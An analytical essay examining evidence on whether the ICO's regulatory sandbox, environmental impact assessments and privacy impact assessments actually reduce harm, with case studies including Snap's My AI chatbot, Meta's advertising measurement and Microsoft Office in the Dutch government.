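Our Future Health aims to run Britain's largest ever health research programme. Volunteers give blood samples and answer questionnaires, and approved researchers use the data. The programme had intended to rely on consent as its legal ground for storing the data. The ICO pointed out that volunteers asked for several consents at once might not know what they were agreeing to. It also doubted that they could fully withdraw, because the programme could not remove their data from finished research. Our Future Health switched to legitimate interests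 and scientific research as its legal grounds.

Both sides credit this change to the sandbox, which makes the link firmer than in the gambling case. Volunteers will hardly notice it, because they still give separate consent to take part in research and can still withdraw at any time. They gain a more honest account of their rights, which is a useful but small protection. The ICO also advised the programme to treat data as personal even after removing names, because a few staff can link it back to individuals. Our Future Health says this "affirmed our view", so it would probably have treated the data that way without the advice.

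FlyingBinary was developing an online service for patients with conditions such as eating disorders. According to the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Insights Report 2024* (2024), it had planned to make acute patients share data with their clinician, but switched all sharing off by default after talks with the ICO. Patients have more control as a result, but a clinician might now miss a warning sign, and the ICO reports no evidence on that risk. Thames Valley Police, which was combining records from several public bodies to study the causes of serious violence, cut the amount of personal data it planned to use, though the ICO does not say by how much.

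A product can change during a sandbox for reasons unrelated to the sandbox. The drug company Novartis entered the ICO's sandbox planning to use voice technology in patient care and left offering the National Health Service a product with the voice function switched off. In its 2021 review, the ICO says that Novartis's priorities had changed because of the pandemic, so comparing the two versions alone could give the sandbox too much credit.

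### A cancer chatbot and an advertising system

The Cancer Awareness Trust planned a free website where people could ask a generative AI system about cancer. The system would look up passages in a library that cancer specialists had checked, and a commercial AI model would use those passages to write an answer. People could use it without an account, or create a profile with details such as their treatment history and the stage of their cancer.

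The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2026) identifies several risks. People might type far more into a free text box than the service needed, including details of a relative's illness. IP addresses, location data and the typed questions could identify someone even in the version without an account, which looked anonymous. The AI could give wrong or biased answers, users could treat them as medical advice, and a message could be worded to make the system ignore its instructions.

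The trust submitted two versions of its impact assessment. The second described the flow of data more clearly and set stronger limits on what the service would collect. The ICO also noted better plans for redacting what users typed and keeping less of it in system logs, but still wanted more information on how the trust would share and anonymise data and keep the library up to date. The trust went into liquidation before the ICO published its report in March 2026.

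This sandbox project improved a document, but nobody can know whether it would have improved the website. The ICO does not report how often a prototype answered wrongly, which is what a cancer patient would most need to know. Checking about 300 answers and finding none dangerous would have put the rate of dangerous answers below roughly 1%, by the rule for harm-free trials.

Meta's project dealt with how advertisers learn whether people who saw an advert later bought the product, which they often do by tracking individuals across websites. Meta proposed a system in which the user's device remembers the advert and produces a coded value after a purchase. The system splits this value between two independent companies. If the value is 7, one company might get 412 and the other −405. Neither number reveals anything alone, but when each company totals its numbers for thousands of people, the two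 totals add up to the correct sum. The companies also add random error, so that the advertiser receives useful totals in which no single purchase stands out.

The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2025) concludes that Meta's system would still need the user's consent, because it stores information on the user's device and reads it back. ICO staff expected the data to count as personal at every stage before the final totals, which might be anonymous if the settings were strict enough. They also noted that an advertiser could cheat by repeatedly putting one customer alone in a category or by matching the results against its own sales records, and that the two companies holding the halves of the data could collude or merge. The ICO advised Meta to start from strict settings and test them, to limit how much each person contributes to a dataset, and to consider a public register of the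 settings that organisations choose.

Meta's design evolved during the project, but the ICO doesn't link any specific change to its advice. The case counts against the fear that a regulator becomes a "cheerleader" for the firms it admits. According to Figueiredo (2025), Meta was disappointed and complained that the sandbox should promote innovation, not only advise on compliance. Meta's statement in the exit report is much milder, promising to continue "with the ICO guidance in mind", and the report doesn't reveal the disagreement.

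The ICO's exit reports have general weaknesses as evidence. The ICO decides what goes in them and when to publish them, after showing the participant a draft. The participant wants the public's trust and the ICO wants good applicants, so both prefer a positive account. The reports also stop when the participant leaves the sandbox, usually before launch. According to the ICO's list of past participants, West Yorkshire Police left in November 2025 with a tool that helps officers predict whether serious harm will follow a domestic abuse incident within 12 months. The tool can be tested on old cases, but only a follow-up a year or more after officers start using it could show whether it helps protect victims.

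### Satisfied participants

The ICO's own reviews mostly report participants' opinions of the service. In 2021 the ICO reported satisfaction levels of 90%. The 2024 review covers 14 later participants, who gave the team an average of 9.1 out of 10 for the application stage. Thirteen of them gave the planning stage an average of 9.7. Eight completed a survey at the end, and all eight agreed that they understood their legal duties better and felt more confident about developing products that respect privacy. Two estimated that the sandbox had saved them £100,000 to £499,999 each, and two more estimated £20,000 to £49,999.

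The survey answers are weak evidence that the sandbox improves how participants handle data, though the ICO calls them a "strong indicator". Organisations that have just received free expert help are likely to be grateful, and they can feel confident about the law without obeying it. The ICO also noticed that the most candid participants seemed to learn the most. That may well be true, but those participants were perhaps also the most careful before they joined.

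The ICO should be able to produce better data, because organisations must report serious data breaches to it and the public can complain to it. It could compare participants' records with those of similar organisations. Even a list of breaches and complaints for each product would be more informative than a satisfaction score. Instead, in a letter on economic growth, the ICO (2026) cited its estimate that its work as a whole brought businesses £233 million of value over five years.

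An outside evaluation of a neighbouring scheme has the same limits. *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund Evaluation* (2020), published by BEIS, then the UK's business department, presents the research firm Kantar's study of a government fund for regulators' innovation projects. The ICO project in it was the Innovation Hub, which advises other regulators and is separate from the sandbox. For each project, Kantar held two one-hour interviews with the regulator's staff and two half-hour interviews with organisations that had benefited, chosen from names the regulator supplied. The Financial Conduct Authority praised the Hub's help with an event on privacy technology. The Gambling Commission was also positive, but said that no product had yet come out of the work. ICO staff thought the wider effects were still difficult to identify. Four interviews with people close to a project, a few weeks after it ends,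 can show that they found it useful, but hardly that it made anyone's data safer.

### From sandbox to guidance

The ICO has used some of the sandbox's lessons in its guidance. The project with Yoti, whose technology estimates people's ages, led the ICO to amend its definition of when biometric data, such as measurements of a face, gets the law's special protection. That definition applies to every organisation using such data. FlyingBinary's project contributed to a framework on children's best interests online, and work with Onfido, which checks identities remotely, informed the ICO's guidance on AI.

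In most of these cases the ICO uses loose phrases such as "fed into" and does not quote the wording before and after, so outsiders have to rely on its claim that the sandbox made a difference. Jisc, which provides digital services to universities, shared its lessons more directly. It used its time in the sandbox to prepare a code of practice on analysing student data, with a template for the impact assessment, and universities that have never dealt with the ICO can use both.

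Lessons can take years to become final guidance. By November 2021, staff had noticed that several participants believed encrypting data made it anonymous, which is wrong if the organisation keeps the key. They told colleagues who were preparing guidance on the subject. That guidance was still a draft in July 2024, and the ICO had published the final version by September 2025. In the meantime, Zamna, a company that checks airline passengers' documents, needed help with a similar question.

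The ICO also says its scheme helped inspire privacy sandboxes in France and Norway. Norway's project reports, like the ICO's, are a regulator's account of its own work.

### The plan for exemptions

In 2025 the ICO proposed going beyond advice with an "experimentation regime", under which it would promise not to enforce certain requirements during controlled trials. IAPP's *New ICO regulatory commitments aim to support economic progress* describes the proposal, which would start with the consent rules for privacy-preserving advertising that the ICO had told Meta to follow. In its report on Meta, the ICO says that the project added to its understanding of such technology while it reviewed how strictly to enforce those rules. What a regulator learns from a sandbox can therefore lead to weaker enforcement as well as new protection. People would benefit if the new systems replaced individual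 tracking, but if advertisers used both, people would still be tracked and would lose the choice of whether to consent to the new systems.

In July 2026 the ICO concluded that a broader sandbox, with time-limited exemptions from selected data protection rules, was feasible, but that Parliament would have to pass a law to create it. According to MLex (2026), the ICO reasoned that existing sandboxes do little for live-data tests near the limits of the law or for questions that involve several regulators. The new scheme would need safeguards for people's rights and for the ICO's independence. UKTN's *ICO explores new data protection sandbox* (2026) reports that the government will decide whether to go ahead, and that the ICO promised meanwhile to make its present sandbox faster and its conclusions clearer.

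An exemption would let an organisation use people's data in ways the law now forbids. Compensation can replace a lost payment but cannot make a leaked medical record secret again, so a cap on the number of people involved and a duty to delete their data would matter more here.

The scheme would also be far too small for a statistical study of harm. *UK data-law exemptions for AI could bring significant benefits, regulator says* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports an estimate of about 36 participants through 2040, or two or three a year.

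A new law would not by itself produce the missing evidence either. The gambling operators needed no exemption for their live trial, and the ICO had already included the trial in the sandbox plan. The ICO left before the trial began, partly because it needed the staff elsewhere.

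## Audits of environmental impact assessments

The ICO's sandbox is young and small, and its exit reports usually cover only the period before launch. American agencies, however, have written environmental impact assessments since 1970, so researchers can check their forecasts against finished projects.

Most of these assessments are short. Ruple, Pleune and Heiny, in *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation*, put the number of federal decisions under NEPA at about 50,000 a year. Only about 1% involve an environmental impact statement, the full report that agencies must write when they expect significant damage. For the rest, agencies write a shorter assessment or use a categorical exclusion, which covers types of action that normally do little harm. Zapatka and Landau (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, found that agencies used categorical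 exclusions for 91% of roughly 32,000 energy-related actions. Research has concentrated on the full statements, so it mostly covers projects that agencies expected to be damaging.

### Did the forecasts come true?

*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) followed up 28 British projects that had won planning permission. The auditors visited the sites, interviewed people and read the files to check 865 predictions. They could check only 488, because the rest were too vague, lacked data or depended on timing. Almost four in five of the checked predictions (383) were accurate or nearly so. Because the other 377 could not be checked, the share for all 865 predictions could be anywhere from 44% to 88%.

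American auditors in the 1980s checked 239 forecasts from 29 impact statements. They found few that were plainly wrong, but only 30% were clearly close to what happened. Almost as many counted as accurate mainly because they were vague. For example, a forecast of "some increase in traffic noise" would be right whether the noise rose by 1 decibel or by 15, even though a 15-decibel rise would make the traffic sound nearly three times as loud.

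Both audits found very few unpredicted harms, with only six across the 28 British projects. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to new technology, because assessors know what earlier roads did to streams and neighbours and have no such record for a new type of product. The auditors may also have missed slow harms, such as pollution that takes decades to reach a well.

Forecast accuracy does not measure whether an assessment reduced harm. A statement can correctly predict that a road will destroy 10 hectares of wetland without preventing the loss. If the developer moves the road because of the forecast, the forecast turns out wrong even though the assessment worked. The British audit also covered only projects that had received permission, so it left out those that a council refused or the developer abandoned because the forecast harm was so severe.

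### Scoring the documents

Grading impact statements costs less than visiting the sites. Reviewers typically use a checklist to grade how well a statement describes the project and its surroundings, predicts the effects, deals with alternatives and mitigation, and explains all this to ordinary readers. They can tell from the statement whether it has a chapter on alternatives, but not whether anyone seriously considered choosing one.

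Grades are also hard to compare across offices and decades, because assessors don't record the same things. Carrasco, Blank and Sills (2006), in *Characterizing environmental impact statements for road projects in North Carolina, USA*, analysed statements from a 20-year period and found substantial variation in what they reported about the project and the site, and even in how they defined an impact. These were all road projects in one state, so comparisons between countries must be harder still. Zapatka and Landau found that three American agencies cover damage to the view under different headings, "Visual Resources", "Aesthetics" and "Scenic Resources".

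Another approach is to follow each topic from the first description of a project to the final permit. Kørnøv, Christensen and Nielsen did this for Danish industrial and infrastructure projects in *Mission Impossible*, as part of an evaluation of 36 assessments for the country's environment ministry. The impact statements covered landscape, wildlife and cultural heritage as well as pollution. But when county officials judged which effects of an industrial project were significant, they mostly kept to familiar ones such as smoke, smell and waste, and the measures they required largely mirrored ordinary pollution law. None of the statements assessed cumulative effects, meaning the combined damage from a project and others around it.

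Kørnøv and colleagues suggest that officials were following habit, lacked methods for measuring effects such as landscape damage, and were unsure what they could legally regulate. The impact statements would have scored well on a checklist that rewards breadth, though few of the topics they covered affected what the developers had to do.

Health effects illustrate the problem. The EU directive behind the Danish rules lists human beings first among the things to assess, yet only 42% of the industrial statements and 18% of the infrastructure statements described effects on the population. All of them covered air, so they probably covered health indirectly. But a forecast of a factory's dust emissions doesn't include how many people will fall ill, so anyone who later counted the illnesses would have no prediction to compare them with.

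### When projects changed

An assessment can change a project before the developer applies, during the review, through conditions on the approval, or by leading the authority to refuse. In the Danish evaluation, developers had modified about half the projects before formally applying. More than 90% of the projects changed during the formal process, but most of those changes were minor.

The first published draft already includes project changes made early in the assessment, so a study that compares it with the final version will understate what assessment achieves. Early changes are also the hardest to attribute to the assessment, because developers also redesign projects at that stage to save money.

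British studies found more modest effects. *The Effect of Environmental Assessment on UK Local Planning Authority Decisions* (Wood and Jones, 1997) used documents and interviews to study 40 cases and found a "gradual rather than a revolutionary effect". The main benefit was better information for planners. To a lesser extent, assessments helped them set conditions and modify proposals, though some cases showed no such benefits. In *Environmental assessment in the UK planning process* (Jones, Wood and Dipper), which covers the same 40 cases, most participants thought assessment had helped, although its performance was mixed. Like the ICO's satisfaction scores, participants' opinions are weak evidence about harm.

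The most favourable American figures come from Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*. They examined 108 impact statements from a 22-year period and recorded which changes agencies attributed to public comments. Agencies changed the alternatives under consideration in 78 statements and credited the public in 69 of them. They changed the mitigation plan in 45 statements and the preferred option in 21 of 104, crediting the public each time.

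Some of the study's percentages don't fit together. Stava and colleagues report that comments led to substantive changes in 62% of cases overall, yet to changed alternatives in 64%. They also report a new preferred option in 11% of cases, but 21 of 104 is 20%. The definitions may differ, so the raw counts are probably more reliable. A bigger doubt is whether the agencies' explanations are true. An agency has good reason to tell members of the public that their comments mattered, and it is hard to believe that an agency's own engineers never prompted a change to a mitigation plan.

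Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019), in *How Does Stakeholder Involvement Affect Environmental Impact Assessment?*, found much less change between the draft and final statements for water and energy projects. They used software to measure the share of each statement that dealt with each type of impact, and these shares hardly changed. Both results can be true, because moving a pipeline 200 metres away from a spring changes the design but barely alters the share of the text about water. Still, the finding suggests that most changes are adjustments to a project whose main features the agency has already settled, much as in Denmark.

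Refusals are the hardest outcome to find in the data. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 final statements, of which 1,768 had a signed decision by the end of November 2024. The other 7% include projects still awaiting a decision and any that the agency or the developer had dropped. The Council, a White House office, left out statements that agencies withdrew before finishing them. These figures therefore can't show how often a bad forecast stops a project, which would be the largest effect an assessment could have.

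### With and without an assessment

A developer can change a plan without reducing the damage, so researchers would ideally compare environmental outcomes with and without an assessment. Ulibarri and colleagues write that there is "scant evidence of its environmental, social, or economic impacts".

Researchers lack good records as well as a fair comparison group. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that agencies did not routinely track how many analyses they carried out. A government laboratory has now collected more than 120,000 documents from about 60,000 reviews, and Zapatka and Landau used this collection. But the documents predate the projects, so they can't show what happened to a river afterwards. Environmental damage also has no common unit like the injury crash. And a large American project must satisfy separate laws on water, air and endangered species, so any of these laws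 may be the reason a stream stays clean.

The Danish evaluation comes closest to the ideal because it compares each project with its own earlier version, which controls for differences between projects. But it compares two plans, and nobody built the earlier one, so there is no measurement of how much worse it would have been.

Researchers could learn more by comparing projects just above and below a size threshold. Suppose an agency requires a full impact statement for solar farms above 100 megawatts. Farms of 95 and 105 megawatts should be similar apart from the review, and satellite images taken five years later could show how much land each had cleared per megawatt. Developers might spoil the comparison by building 99-megawatt farms to avoid the review. An unusual number of farms just below the threshold would reveal this, and would still measure how much developers want to avoid review.

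### How courts made the reports matter

NEPA only informs decisions, so an impact assessment needs outside pressure to affect them. For decades that pressure came mainly from the threat of lawsuits, which dates from 1971, when a federal appeals court ruled that judges could review whether agencies had followed the law.

*Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race 2020) reviewed 1,499 court opinions from 13 years and found that opponents had challenged only one decision in 450. That average includes a very large number of categorical exclusions, which opponents have little reason to challenge. At 50,000 decisions a year, the rate implies about 110 cases annually. If half of them concerned the 500 or so full environmental impact statements, about one full statement in nine would end up in court, a serious risk for a developer planning a large project.

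The protection was uneven, however. In a study of 15 years of NEPA lawsuits, Adelman and Glicksman found that judges' party affiliation influenced how strictly they reviewed agencies, most of all when the law's environmental aims conflicted with the sitting president's politics. Whether a weak report survived could therefore depend on the judge.

The Utah railway case shows how much power the courts had and how much they have lost. The Surface Transportation Board held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and wrote more than 3,600 pages before it approved the line in December 2021. In 2023 an appeals court struck down the approval, mainly because the Board had not fully studied the extra oil drilling and refining. Construction had not begun when the Supreme Court overturned that ruling in May 2025.

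In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the U.S. Supreme Court's majority opinion requires judges to defer to an agency's choices within "a broad zone of reasonableness". All eight justices who took part agreed on the result, though three did so in a separate opinion, according to SCOTUSblog's page on the case. A court can still overturn a project's approval because of a faulty report, but only if there is reason to believe that a fuller one might have led the agency to refuse. Opponents will find that hard to show, because the agency has already approved the project. In *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, a lawyer's commentary, Marotta expects more projects to go ahead even when a court finds a mistake.

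Other parts of the system have weakened too. The Council on Environmental Quality rescinded its government-wide NEPA rules in April 2025, and Zapatka and Landau report that agencies have reduced their requirements for gathering and acting on public comments. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission cited the Supreme Court's ruling when it changed one of its requirements for environmental analysis (Waters, 2026, *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*). A case about a hazardous-waste permit in Guam, argued in October 2026, will test whether renewing such a permit requires any environmental review.

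Congress may go further. On November 19, 2026, the Senate passed a bill on energy and infrastructure permits (Geman 2026, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*). The bill would tighten deadlines for reviews, and critics warn that it would also narrow access to the courts (Jones 2026, *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*). In October, Farber (2026) had already concluded in *What's Left of NEPA?* that the law had been dramatically weakened over the past three years.

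The agencies that Stava and colleagues studied knew that ignoring a comment could lead to a lawsuit, so this older evidence may overstate how much agencies will change now.

### Neighbours and inspectors

In the Danish evaluation, Kørnøv and colleagues counted 725 occasions on which somebody raised an issue about one of the 36 projects, and more than 80% of them arose from the two public hearings. In industrial cases, only 11 of the 116 issues came from officials, politicians and applicants outside the hearings. Officials were already dealing with many of the public's points, but some contained new information. People who live beside a site know local details, such as which field floods in winter, and they have no reason to play down the harm.

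Comments depend on who takes part. Infrastructure projects drew an average of 47 points each, and livestock farms only 7. A pig farm has fewer neighbours than a motorway, but it might still seriously damage a stream.

Hearings and lawsuits do not guarantee that a developer will keep its promises after approval. Tinker et al. (2005) report that mitigation measures in England were often treated as non-binding proposals, and stress that authorities need to write the measures into conditions, then monitor and enforce them. Even with binding conditions, compliance is incomplete. When Australian officials audited projects with conditions on land clearing or environmental offsets, about one in seven appeared to be breaking them. The officials had acted against 13 projects and were still investigating another 19. The better mitigation plans that Stava and colleagues counted can have prevented harm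 only where they were carried out, which the study does not cover because it ends with the final decision.

### Is the delay worth it?

Critics say environmental reviews do more harm than good, mainly because they delay useful projects. Between 2010 and 2018, a full environmental impact statement took an average of 4.5 years from the first public notice to the decision, according to the Council on Environmental Quality.

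Delay can itself harm the environment. A 200-megawatt solar farm that runs at a quarter of its capacity on average produces about 438,000 megawatt-hours a year. If it replaces gas power that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, each year of delay adds about 175,000 tonnes of emissions. Zapatka and Landau found that a full environmental impact statement for a solar project took a median of 21 months, which would add about 307,000 tonnes if nothing else was holding the project up.

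Defenders reply that such long reviews are unusual and that other problems often cause the delay. The median time from first notice to final statement fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024. The older average of 4.5 years also counted the wait for a decision after the report was finished, and a few extremely slow cases pulled it up. Some of the time isn't spent on the review, because agencies and developers pause work without recording the pauses. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, concludes that reviews are rarely the main cause of delay, and Hudson, in a law review article, calls the complaint a popular misconception. Zapatka and Landau, more cautiously, point to financing and staffing as other causes of delay but say that they have not yet tested whether NEPA was responsible.

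I would not put much weight on the argument that 99% of decisions avoid a full environmental impact statement. That figure counts a small research grant the same as a power line across three states, and the 1% includes many of the projects that matter most.

Faster reviews also have drawbacks. The free-market R Street Institute (2021) found that agencies that spent longer preparing their environmental review documents tended to win more often in court. The Forest Service, which completes its reviews quickly, was 1.4 times as likely as other agencies to face a lawsuit. Speed may not be the cause, since logging in national forests attracts determined opponents however long the review takes.

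Congress has also tried to shorten the reports. A 2023 law limits most full statements to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, excluding appendices. Zapatka and Landau found that the median energy statement fell from 260 pages to 212 after the law passed, and that 35% still exceeded 300. They did not examine whether the shorter statements were worse.

A more promising way to save time is to study a whole region or programme once and then write a shorter statement for each project in it. For low-carbon energy projects, these shorter statements took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 for ordinary ones. The samples are small, and the figures exclude the time agencies spent on the broad study. But this method keeps public comments and site-specific forecasts, while a strict deadline or a limit on lawsuits could weaken the pressure that made agencies change their plans.

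## Privacy impact assessments: document quality, enforcement and design changes

Environmental assessments had the most effect when neighbours and judges read them. Privacy impact assessments, the equivalent for uses of personal data, have far fewer readers. Companies seldom publish them, the law requires no public hearing, and assessors rarely consult the people whose data is at stake. Most of the benefit must therefore come from writers who take the assessment seriously, or from someone with power over the project who insists on reading it.

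### The legal duties

The E-Government Act of 2002 requires American federal agencies to write a privacy impact assessment (PIA) before they develop or buy a computer system that handles identifiable personal information. A senior official must review the assessment, and the agency must publish it where practicable. According to *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008), the White House budget office also required agencies to discuss alternatives, explain their final design and identify the choices they made "as a result of performing the PIA". Truthful answers to that last requirement would provide a record of design changes. But the Act gives the public no say while an agency is writing its assessment, and in 2006 a federal court let one agency keep its drafts secret because they predated its decision.

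Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires assessments of high-risk uses of personal data to describe the planned use, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out measures to address them. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU.

Article 36 requires organisations to consult the regulator before starting a high-risk project. Regulators apply this only when the risk remains high after safeguards, though the literal wording covers any project that would be high-risk without them, which is nearly every project with an assessment. Once consulted, regulators have eight weeks to give written advice, or up to 14 in complex cases.

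### Missing and late assessments

For the 2006 financial year, American agencies reported that 16% of the systems covered by the law lacked a complete or current assessment. The share was 76% at the Department of Homeland Security, 63% at the Department of Defense and 50% at the Environmental Protection Agency.

The overall figure for missing assessments is probably too low. Some agencies used different definitions and reported more assessments than they had covered systems, including the State Department (151%) and Housing and Urban Development (254%). If the budget office simply added the numbers up, a surplus at one agency would hide gaps at another. Suppose two agencies have 100 systems each, and one reports 151 assessments while the other reports 24. The combined total would suggest that 12.5% of their systems lack an assessment, but the true share is at least 38%.

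Completion rates also depend on agencies knowing what systems they have. When GAO examined the subject again in 2022, officials and privacy experts said that privacy offices did not always know which systems held personal information. They also said that some assessments started too late to affect decisions, and that privacy offices could not hold other staff accountable for failing to write them. Bamberger and Mulligan had described much the same weaknesses 14 years earlier.

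Campaigners have tried to enforce the law themselves. EPIC (2024), an American privacy group, says that Homeland Security, the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Postal Service have all failed to complete required assessments over the past decade. EPIC's *Privacy Impact Assessments* describes a lawsuit filed in 2011 that forced Homeland Security to hand over one assessment and related records. EPIC looks for failures, so its list doesn't show how common they are.

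### What the people who write them report

For companies, the evidence comes mainly from the people who carry out the assessments. In *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild*, Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues (2024) searched four databases and identified 45 studies of assessments in real use. Eleven were chapters of one 2012 book, and 17 were first-hand accounts, some of them about a company's own procedures. Only four used surveys. Several of the studies reported little evidence that assessments achieve their aims.

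Many of the problems in the review fit the pessimistic theory that assessments are mostly paperwork. Organisations started assessments after the design was fixed, thought more about risks to themselves than to customers, and then put the document "on a shelf". Consultants depended on the clients they were assessing, and one reported tension over the final report, where the main problems were masked to make it less useful to critics. But other studies in the review reported that assessments made developers justify the data they collected and find better ways of handling it.

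More recent interviews suggest that making assessments compulsory did not fix this. For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 practitioners in 17 countries in early 2025, almost seven years after the EU duty took effect. Five of them said assessment was mostly an afterthought. Twelve had no explicit criterion for deciding whether an assessment was good enough, and one said it is very hard to know whether its answers are accurate without testing them. Of the 21 who discussed involving the people whose data was used, 11 said this happened rarely or never.

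The first step, deciding whether a project needs an assessment, was a weak point. One interviewee warned against simply asking staff whether a project uses personal data, because they can wrongly answer no and avoid the assessment. Asking whether it uses names or fingerprints makes that mistake harder to make. Eleven practitioners talked about checking afterwards that the promised safeguards existed. Some followed up, while others had little or no way of finding out. One said that projects could go ahead before staff had finished building the safeguards.

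Two interviewees said that they stop projects whose risks are too high. Stopping a project is the strongest kind of design change, but the study gives no examples or numbers. Wairimu and colleagues also recruited through their own professional networks, and two of the three researchers had worked on the earlier review, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Consulting the regulator before launch

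If organisations judged their own projects frankly, some would conclude that a high risk remained and consult the regulator. Neither study reports how often this happens in a year or what regulators reply. Wairimu and colleagues' interviewees had carried out more than 2,000 assessments in total, many outside the EU. Only three interviewees mentioned consulting the regulator, and they described the rule rather than a time they had used it.

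Consultation is therefore probably rare. Safeguards may nearly always reduce the risk enough, or assessors may have learned to rate the remaining risk as "medium" regardless of the actual risk. A yearly count of consultations would not show which explanation is right, but a regulator could find out by drawing a random sample of assessments that ended in "medium" and having its own staff rate the same projects without seeing the company's scores.

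### Two launches delayed in Ireland

Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator supervises them for the whole EU. On February 3, 2020, Facebook told the regulator that a dating service would open in the EU ten days later. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Facebook dating feature* (2020), this was the first the regulator had heard of it, and Facebook had not supplied its impact assessment. Officers went to Facebook's offices to get the documents, and Facebook postponed the launch.

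Facebook replied that it had completed the assessment before the planned launch and shared it when the regulator asked, according to a news agency report carried by Rappler. Both accounts can be true, because a company has to send in its assessment only if it decides that a high risk remains.

The service opened in Europe in October 2020, about eight months late. The regulator had publicly complained about short notice and missing documents but named no particular danger, so there is no way to estimate how much harm the delay prevented. Facebook had offered the service in the United States since 2019, and the complaint rate there could have served as a baseline for the European version.

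In a similar case in June 2023, the Irish regulator told reporters that it had not seen an impact assessment for Google's chatbot Bard, and Google postponed the EU launch. Bard launched there in July with clearer information for users and more control over their data, and Google agreed to report back after three months. The new information and controls made it easier for people to protect their own data if they read the notices and found the settings, but they did not make the chatbot's answers more reliable.

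### Snap's five assessments

Britain's ICO dealt with a chatbot that was already in use, My AI, which runs on OpenAI's technology and which Snap had added to its messaging app Snapchat. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in Britain, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023). The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) reconstructs what Snap wrote and when, which makes this the best documented of the regulators' cases.

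Snap dated its first assessment February 24, 2023 and launched its My AI chatbot to paying subscribers three days later. On April 19 it opened the chatbot to all British users, one day before a meeting with the ICO. When the ICO asked for the assessment in May, Snap was "not minded to share it at this stage". It handed over the documents only after the ICO made a formal legal demand.

The first four versions rated the risks in single words, without giving reasons. In the first weeks, more than a third of the chatbot's daily users in Britain were aged 13 to 17, and Snap wrote that the risks would be "compounded" for them. Snap rated harm to this group as "probable" and "significant" and the risk remaining after safeguards as "high", and recorded that it accepted this risk. The first two versions contained no safeguards specifically for children.

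Going by its documents, Snap should have consulted the ICO before launching. Snap replied that the word "high" was a mistake. A senior executive signed a statement that executives had settled on "medium" in meetings just before the launch, and that nobody had noticed the error as it was copied from one version to the next. The ICO noted inconsistencies in Snap's account but accepted it, and found no breach of the duty to consult. The finding rested on what executives recalled deciding, because all four documents contradicted their account.

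In October 2023 the ICO issued a provisional notice that would have made Snap stop using British users' data for the chatbot until it had produced an acceptable assessment. Snap delivered a fifth version on November 22. It described seven general risks, rated each before and after safeguards, gave reasons, and explained why Snap had rejected other measures. It also addressed each of the 15 principles in the ICO's code on children's data.

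The product also changed modestly. The early assessments had relied on a notice telling new users not to share sensitive information. Snap then removed this instruction from the notice and left it on a support page, despite evidence that users were sharing such information. It introduced a reworded notice in December 2023. By February 2024 parents could switch the chatbot off on a teenager's account. Snap also used the lower of a user's stated and estimated age when instructing the chatbot to give age-appropriate answers. The dates suggest that the threat of a ban led to the new notice and probably the parents' switch. Its role in the use of age data is less clear, because Snap was already passing on users' stated ages in July 2023.

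The ICO closed the case in May 2024 after checking that Snap's fifth assessment had considered each question the law lists. It did not judge whether the assessment was right. For example, it took no view on whether Snap was reasonable to conclude that people would, if anything, be more cautious with My AI than with older online services. It also made no finding on whether Snap otherwise handled the data lawfully. In an earlier case, the High Court had set a similarly low standard, under which an assessment would fail if its approach was "demonstrably false" or "clearly lacking".

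My AI stayed available throughout the nearly nine months between its launch and the assessment that satisfied the ICO. Whether teenagers shared fewer secrets or received fewer harmful answers afterwards is unknown. Snap kept a daily log of problems with the chatbot's replies from April to June 2023. Repeating the log a year later, and counting the conversations in each period, would have let Snap compare the rate of problems before and after the changes.

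In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO warned other companies to deal with the risks of generative AI before bringing products to market. The law firm DAC Beachcroft sees regulators increasingly examining whether a company did its assessment properly, as well as whether its use of data was legal. That gives companies a reason to write better assessments, but products will become safer only where writing them changes decisions about the product. In its sandbox, the ICO can at least ask for changes to a draft assessment before the public is exposed to the product.

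### The Dutch government as a demanding customer

The clearest case of an assessment's findings leading to a product change began with a customer, the Dutch government, which used Microsoft software on about 300,000 workstations. A unit in the Ministry of Justice negotiated for all of them. It hired a consultancy to assess the version of Office that civil servants used, and published the result in November 2018 (Privacy Company's *Impact assessment shows privacy risks Microsoft Office ProPlus Enterprise* (2018)).

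The concern was the diagnostic data that Office sends to Microsoft about how people use it. TNW (2018) reported that Microsoft kept this data indefinitely, that customers had no tool for deleting old records, and that some of the data left Europe. A government memo, reposted in PONT Data&Privacy's *Memo* (2019), concluded that Office did not meet all the requirements of EU law and that both Microsoft and the government had to act. Microsoft said it was committed to resolving the concerns.

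The ministry then negotiated with Microsoft and had Privacy Company assess the products again. For Windows, Privacy Company (2019) examined the autumn 2018 version and took account of improvements in the one released at the end of May 2019. That July it reported in *New DPIA on Microsoft Office and Windows software* (2019) that the central government had won new privacy terms but risks remained. The ministry kept commissioning assessments. In November 2019 Microsoft said it would offer terms based on the Dutch ones to its business customers worldwide.

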